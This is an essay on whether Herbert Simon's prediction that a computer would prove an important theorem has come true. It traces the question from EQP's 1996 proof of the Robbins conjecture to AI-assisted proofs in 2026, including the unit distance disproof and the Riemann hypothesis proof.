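In the Robbins case, the program did the searching. The problem concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole introduced in the nineteenth century. Write *x* + *y* for "*x* or *y*" and n(*x*) for "not *x*". In 1933 E. V. Huntington showed that all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from three equations. Two of them say only that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is Huntington's equation:

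n(n(*x*) + *y*) + n(n(*x*) + n(*y*)) = *x*

In words, "*x* and not *y*, or else *x* and *y*" amounts to *x*. Soon afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation, with one "not" fewer, could take its place:

n(n(*x* + *y*) + n(*x* + n(*y*))) = *x*

This means that "*x* or *y*" and "*x* or not *y*" are together equivalent to *x*. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) gives both equations in the form used here, but Colton prints Huntington's equation under Robbins's name. The Robbins equation holds in every Boolean algebra. The problem was to show the converse, that any system obeying it and the two laws about sums must be Boolean. Robbins and Huntington could find neither a proof nor a counterexample, and the logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to many of his students and colleagues, none of whom solved it.

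Steve Winker learned of the Robbins problem from his adviser in 1979. Larry Wos, of the theorem-proving group at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, suggested that he look for extra conditions that would force a Robbins algebra to be Boolean. This was worth trying because, as Winker (1990) pointed out in *Robbins algebra*, any Robbins algebra that wasn't Boolean would have to be infinite, so nobody could find one by trying small examples.

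Argonne's programs easily proved that some conditions, such as *x* + *x* = *x* for every *x*, make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Winker then used ideas from the programs' searches to prove by hand that much weaker conditions are enough. One is that at least one pair of elements *C* and *D* satisfies *C* + *D* = *C*. Another is that at least one pair satisfies n(*C* + *D*) = n(*C*), which is weaker still because it follows from *C* + *D* = *C*. People had thus reduced the problem to showing that every Robbins algebra contains such a pair, but nobody showed this for more than a decade.

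### How EQP found the proof

William McCune, also at Argonne, wrote a theorem prover called EQP in the early 1990s. Its main advantage was that it treated every way of ordering and bracketing a sum as the same sum. There are 12 ways for three terms and 1,680 for five, and an ordinary prover wastes much of its time turning one into another. Treating them as the same let two formulas match in an enormous number of ways, so McCune added a heuristic that tried only the simplest matches. In his Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Robbins equation*, he writes that the heuristic sometimes cut the inferences from a pair of equations from millions to tens, but that it could also block every path to a proof.

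EQP searched for a proof by contradiction. McCune gave it the Robbins equation and the assumption that n(*x* + *y*) never equals n(*x*), and it derived consequences until two of them contradicted each other. This took fourteen searches with different settings, each lasting several days, and about five weeks of computer time in total. The last search succeeded on 10 October 1996, after about eight days, using 30 megabytes of memory. According to Beeson, the job was running in the background, and nobody noticed that it had finished until a day later.

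The Robbins proof was fifteen lines long, so people could check it themselves, unlike the four-colour computation. McCune also used it to guide OTTER to a more detailed proof, which a very simple separate program then verified. Grabowski later wrote out a version for the proof assistant Mizar in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (2001).

After its first success, EQP also derived Huntington's equation directly from the Robbins equation without Winker's results, though these had already helped show that a proof was within reach. This direct proof is among those listed on the web page for McCune's *Solution of the Robbins Problem*. McCune's choice of search settings mattered too, but he did not supply steps of the proof. This is much less help than the mathematician gave SAM in 1966, and EQP has a good claim to have found the proof in the sense that the weak reading requires.

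### Was the Robbins theorem important?

The *New York Times* reported the Robbins proof on its front page on 10 December 1996, and Beeson gives that as the day when "Simon's prediction came true". His verdict depends partly on his paraphrase of the prediction, that computers would "prove new mathematical theorems", which leaves out "discover" and "important". By that standard SAM's lemma could also count, and it came before the deadline, but Beeson mentions it only in a footnote, where he says a program was "involved in the solution of an open problem".

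Others were less impressed at the time. On the day of the *Times* story, Burkhead (1996), in *breakthrough in AI*, a message to a mailing list, agreed that this was not a toy problem, since able mathematicians had worked on it. But he placed it on the fringe between mathematics and logic, and thought a theorem about Boolean algebra was very different from one about complex analysis. He also pointed out that people had given the program its conjecture. He would have preferred a workbench that helped mathematicians as a word processor helps writers. Dubuque (1996), writing from MIT, reposted his old message on brute force and intuition and said the Robbins proof gave him no reason to add to it.

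Argonne made modest claims for the Robbins proof. In *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, the laboratory listed "a few theoretical applications", about the size of axiom systems, and said it knew of no practical ones. It also disputed the newspaper's statement that earlier conjectures proved by computer had been easy, saying that many of those proofs were quite difficult. McCune wrote in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics that mathematicians had studied EQP's proofs carefully but had gained little insight into the problem. As of 2000, every known proof was based on EQP's.

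The Robbins problem was hard, since people had failed to solve it for more than sixty years, but difficulty doesn't make a theorem important. Few results depend on this one, it doesn't connect distant areas of mathematics, and mathematicians haven't used ideas from its proof elsewhere. Like SAM's lemma, it is famous largely because a computer proved it, although Tarski's interest shows that logicians cared about the question long before then. On the weak reading, the proof falls just short of fulfilling the prediction, or fulfils it if a well-known puzzle in logic counts as important.

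### Colton's audit

In his 2002 survey, the fullest direct assessment of the prediction, Colton counted the Robbins theorem as an important theorem that a prover had proved. He still concluded that the prediction had not come true, because EQP did not think of the conjecture. He and Beeson agree about what the program did. They disagree about whether it fulfilled the prediction, because Colton reads "discover and prove" strictly.

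Colton contrasts EQP with Graffiti, a program by Siemion Fajtlowicz that made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Graffiti took numbers that describe a graph and looked for inequalities between sums of them. It discarded trivial or weak candidates and tested the rest on a database of graphs. If a conjecture survived and Fajtlowicz couldn't easily prove it, he recorded it and sent it to specialists.

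His conjecture 18 is typical. It concerns the fewest colours a graph needs if joined points must differ, and the graph's radius, which is the greatest distance from the most central point to any other. The conjecture was that the sum of these two numbers is never more than the largest number of lines meeting at one point plus the number of points where that many lines meet. For a triangle the sums are 3 + 1 and 2 + 3, so it holds, but a graph theorist later found a graph for which it fails. Other conjectures fared better, and by 2002 mathematicians had published more than 60 papers investigating them. People had to prove the resulting theorems, which Colton thought particularly important because they put limits on quantities that take a lot of computation to find.

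A few programs had both formed conjectures and proved them. The Argonne team generated candidate formulas exhaustively and used OTTER to find single equations that can replace all the usual axioms for groups, a basic structure in algebra. Colton's own program, HR, invented concepts, found patterns in examples and passed the resulting conjectures to OTTER. One theorem it produced this way is about multiplication tables in which (*a* × *b*) × (*b* × *a*) always equals *a*. In these tables, *a* × *b* and *b* × *a* are different whenever *a* and *b* are different. The proof takes two lines. If the products were equal, (*a* × *b*) × (*b* × *a*) and (*b* × *a*) × (*a* × *b*) would be equal too, but the first is *a* and the second is *b*.

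Such results meet every condition of the strict reading except importance, and Colton allowed that some might one day seem important. The contrast with Graffiti suggests why importance was hard to achieve. Fajtlowicz sent out only the Graffiti conjectures he couldn't easily prove, and their difficulty was part of what made them interesting. A program that had to prove its own conjectures was mostly limited to easy ones.

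### Why it had not happened

Simon gave Colton his own explanation in person, lamenting that researchers in theorem proving had largely given up heuristics for complete methods, which have too many possibilities to search when the theorem is hard. Colton thought he had a point but was being a little unfair. He noted that some provers did use heuristics, and that their main customers were people verifying hardware, software and safety-critical systems, who needed formal and complete proofs more than new mathematics.

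EQP supports both men. It succeeded with a heuristic that gave up the guarantee of finding a proof, the kind of trade Simon had recommended in 1957. It also shows that the builders of provers had not abandoned such methods. However, McCune's heuristic limited how formulas could match, and it had little to do with the human problem-solving that Simon and Newell had learned about from Pólya.

One of Colton's own explanations was that mathematicians had little interest in theorem provers. Many told him that they had all the computer tools they wanted, and very few used provers regularly. Even R. Padmanabhan, who had obtained many new results with OTTER, never ran it himself. He sent his theorems to McCune, who adjusted the settings, ran the program and emailed back the proofs. It is hard to know how much this lack of interest explains, since better provers would probably have attracted more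 mathematicians.

Colton put more weight on the neglect of conjecture-making. Teams had built theorem provers, while programs that formed concepts and conjectures were mostly isolated individual projects, nearly all defunct by 2002. Colton had an obvious stake in this diagnosis because he wrote HR, one of those programs, but it fits the record. EQP drew on decades of work on proof search, and no program had similar work to draw on for choosing what to prove. He hoped that Newell and Simon would "soon be vindicated".

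Simon still stood by his predictions in September 1998, when William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, asked him for a reference for the one about chess. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons. He added in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn." By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, thirty years after the predicted deadline, and EQP had proved the Robbins conjecture. Simon gave no separate verdict on the theorem prediction, so it is unclear whether he thought EQP had fulfilled it.

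## Has the AI mathematics of 2025 and 2026 fulfilled it?

AI has fulfilled the prediction on the weak reading. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, 58 and a half years after the deadline. By November, AI had proved even more important theorems. The strict reading is harder to satisfy, because people had posed all of these problems, and no AI has clearly come up with an important theorem of its own.

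The new systems work very differently from OTTER and EQP, which combined formulas by fixed rules and used heuristics written by programmers. They are language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text, including much mathematics. They write out arguments much as a mathematician would and use known theorems from any field, and their training guides what they try next. The arguments may be wrong, so people or a proof assistant have to check them.

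### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős got more pairs by using a longer distance in the grid. Each point has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes those twelve neighbours one unit away, which gives about 6*n* pairs.

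Longer distances can occur in even more ways. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs that far apart is about *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n*, for some constant *c*. This exponent falls very slowly towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the same happens for every arrangement, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

OpenAI's model proved him wrong. It showed that, for some fixed number δ above zero, there are arrangements of *n* points, with *n* as large as you like, that have at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs. The original proof gave no value for δ, but OpenAI (2026) reported that the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin had shown that 0.014 works. The gain is tiny in practice, since *n* to the power 0.014 doesn't reach 10 until *n* has 72 digits, but it grows without limit as *n* increases.

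The proof treats Erdős's grid points as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, and replaces them with numbers from larger systems called number fields. Each number in such a field has several positions in the plane, and numbers in larger fields have more.

1. Collect the numbers whose positions all lie within a fixed distance of a centre. These will be the points.
2. Find many numbers whose positions all lie exactly one unit from zero. Call these steps.
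3. Adding a step to a point moves it by exactly one unit in every position, so each point has as many partners as there are steps, except near the edge.
4. Keep only one position of each point, which leaves an ordinary set of points in the plane.

If each extra position multiplied the number of points by 10,000 and the number of steps by 10, the number of partners would always be the fourth root of the number of points, however large the field. The real factors are much less favourable, but the principle is the same. The difficulty is finding ever larger fields in which the factors don't get worse. Number theorists had known how to build suitable sequences of fields since the 1960s, but hadn't expected them to matter for points in a plane.

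In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a paper by nine outside mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Sawin explains why people missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one field and collect points from ever larger regions. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever field you choose, so nothing suggested that changing the field would help. The model instead kept the region fixed and enlarged the field. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once tried and failed to build a counterexample from number fields. He had considered letting the fields grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic".

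People did little to help the model find the proof. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model generated the mathematics "in one shot". People then improved the write-up with another AI tool, and the nine mathematicians verified the proof and simplified it to a few pages. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. That version assumes two older theorems without proving them. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached the same central construction without internet access, so the first success was probably not a fluke.

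### Was it important, and was it the first?

The unit distance problem was much better known than the Robbins problem. Alon and colleagues quote a standard reference book's description of it as possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, asked himself whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that deep number theory is more relevant to geometry than they had suspected, but it introduced no new geometric tools.

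Some of the reservations arose because the result was a counterexample. Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he didn't claim this had happened here. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, experts said a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer, since such proofs usually need new ideas that apply to other problems.

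These are reasons to value the result less, but it is still a theorem. Disproving a conjecture means proving its negation, which here took an infinite family of arrangements and an argument covering all of them. Even a single example can settle an important question. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

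No result from 2025 has a comparable claim to fulfilling the prediction. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but Bloom showed within days that it had only found existing solutions, according to the website Live in the Future (2026). AI systems later solved some Erdős problems, which Bloom called much easier. Daniel Litt, also one of the nine, told reporters that the unit distance result was the "unique, interesting result produced autonomously by A.I. so far", according to Smithsonian Magazine. Gowers considered this the first time an AI had solved a famous open problem with no human intervention beyond training it and giving it the problem.

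Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warned that one success doesn't reveal how often AI systems have offered wrong proofs. That rate matters much more to anyone who wants to rely on these systems than it does for judging a forecast that a computer would prove one important theorem. She also thought that a similar group of experts, given a reason to look, would have found the counterexample in about the time spent studying the AI's. That may be true, but in 80 years nobody had looked in the right place.

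The weak reading was therefore satisfied on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced the disproof. For readers who think a counterexample in discrete geometry isn't important enough, it was satisfied in October.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero at infinitely many complex numbers. Apart from some that are easy to locate, these zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that their real parts are all exactly 1/2.

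This matters because the zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is too high by about 130. If no zero has a real part above some number θ, the error in the estimate for primes up to *x* is at most roughly *x* to the power θ. If Riemann's conjecture is true, that bound is roughly the square root of *x*, which is the best possible. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in its usual form, is that no zero has a real part above some fixed θ less than 1. Mathematicians had not been able to prove even that, because they couldn't rule out zeros with real parts closer and closer to 1.

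OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October 2026, as one of 377 results, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Häggström counts 722 manuscripts. Number theorists then worked through the proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that the "vast majority" of the consequences of Riemann's conjecture already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Tao called the result the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years", according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

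The proof relies partly on techniques pioneered by Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Dunn described it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians build on each other's techniques all the time and still get credit for what they prove, so using existing techniques doesn't count against the AI. The month before, an internal OpenAI model had also solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, although a dispute followed over how much credit belonged to human mathematicians.

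### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints much of the announcement and notes that its timeline runs from OpenAI's release on 6 October to 16 November. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a solution around 2035.

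The proof goes back to Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the problem, counting points on a curve. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every point to be counted, just as *x*³ has a triple zero at 0. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if each point counts as *M* zeros, there can be at most *d*/*M* points.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge wrote that he had found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. There he and Claude looked at chains of constructions called theta lifts, in which each lift imitates one repeat. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain whose length is the square root of *X*, which Alpöge expected would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that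 Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge released no paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. People can know the theorem is true without reading those lines, but they need to know that the lines prove the right statement and that the checking software works. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers both points. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that his theorem matches it exactly. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that, assuming standard set theory, they can't accept a false proof.

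Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the work on his university's computers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant for reading. This version passed the same kinds of checks the next day.

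People do not yet understand the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with three AI systems, but the guide depends on thirteen intermediate statements that it doesn't prove. An AI-written version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge considered unreadable. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

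The Riemann hypothesis is far more important than the unit distance conjecture, but the case for crediting a computer with its proof is weaker. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone and that Alpöge drove "a deeply collaborative process". Alpöge's own account supports the second point, since he chose the approach and steered Claude to the right setting. The first point is a guess, and a risky one given the speed of progress during 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to pay. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, quotes its president as saying that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". It seems fairest to treat the theorem as joint work. The weak reading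 of the prediction doesn't depend on this case, because the model that worked on the unit distance conjecture had no such partner.

### Has an AI found an important theorem of its own?

The strict reading requires the computer to supply the statement as well as the proof. A computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fail this test, because Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. Erdős posed the unit distance question but expected the wrong answer, so the model still had to work out which of two opposite statements to prove. Gowers thinks the hint "look for a counterexample" is only one bit of information, but worth more than usual here because nearly everyone believed the conjecture.

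A result from August 2026 comes closer. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. He left the mathematical choices to the model and contributed little besides messages such as "keep going". Anthropic reports that Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. After Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed each other's work. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that a larger share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2 than anyone had proved before.

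Nobody had asked for that particular theorem, but mathematicians had been raising the same percentage since the 1940s. Claude therefore improved a known kind of result rather than thinking of a new one. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis itself. Three months later, the proof of the full hypothesis put all those zeros on the line, which made the new percentage obsolete.

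The best candidates may be intermediate results within the long proofs. To prove a hard theorem, a system has to produce intermediate statements that nobody gave it, as SAM V did by accident in 1966. Rubinstein's check of the original Riemann proof covered 1,484,729 definitions and results, some from existing libraries and many new. If mathematicians find that one of the new results is important in its own right, and that it originated with Claude, the strict reading will have been satisfied in November 2026. They can't judge this until they understand the proof much better.

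Clear examples are also rare because of how people use these systems. Litt observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from "trawling through entire problem lists", whereas a mathematician chooses a few questions out of curiosity. Colton complained in 2002 that researchers neglected programs that make conjectures, and in 2026 most of the effort still went into answering questions. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions too.

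### Must a proof give understanding?

Some people deny that the Riemann result is a proof in the full sense. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should be able to understand a proof, share it and gain insight from it. For most of history, a person who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and others could go through the reasoning themselves instead of taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians came to regard formal proofs as the ideal because every step is explicit, but De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to want a different ideal.

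This objection has more force against the prediction than it may seem, because Simon and Newell had told Bellman that they used their words exactly as people use them of humans, and a human who proves a theorem normally understands the proof. But it applies only to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians understand the unit distance proof well enough to have shortened it, and Arul Shankar, one of the nine, called it a very "human" proof. Number theorists have also explained the quasi-Riemann proof. So the prediction is fulfilled on the weak reading, even by De Toffoli and Duede's standard.

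Their standard also has the odd consequence that if somebody explains Alpöge and Claude's argument clearly next year, it will become a proof without any step having changed. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, puts the worry better by separating generating a proof from verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and finally working it into the standard theory of the subject. People used to treat the first stage as a sign that the others would follow, but AI has made proofs much easier to generate without making them equally easy to digest. In August, three months before Alpöge's announcement, Tao warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain.

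Tao considers the last stage the most valuable, and he may well be right, but the prediction was about the first. Simon said in the same talk that a simple algorithm could check a finished proof, so he probably didn't require that people also find it illuminating. Digestion does matter for judging whether a theorem is important. Mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis was important because they had spent more than a century working out what would follow from it. A theorem that an AI thought of itself would have no such history, so mathematicians would have to understand it before they could tell whether it mattered.
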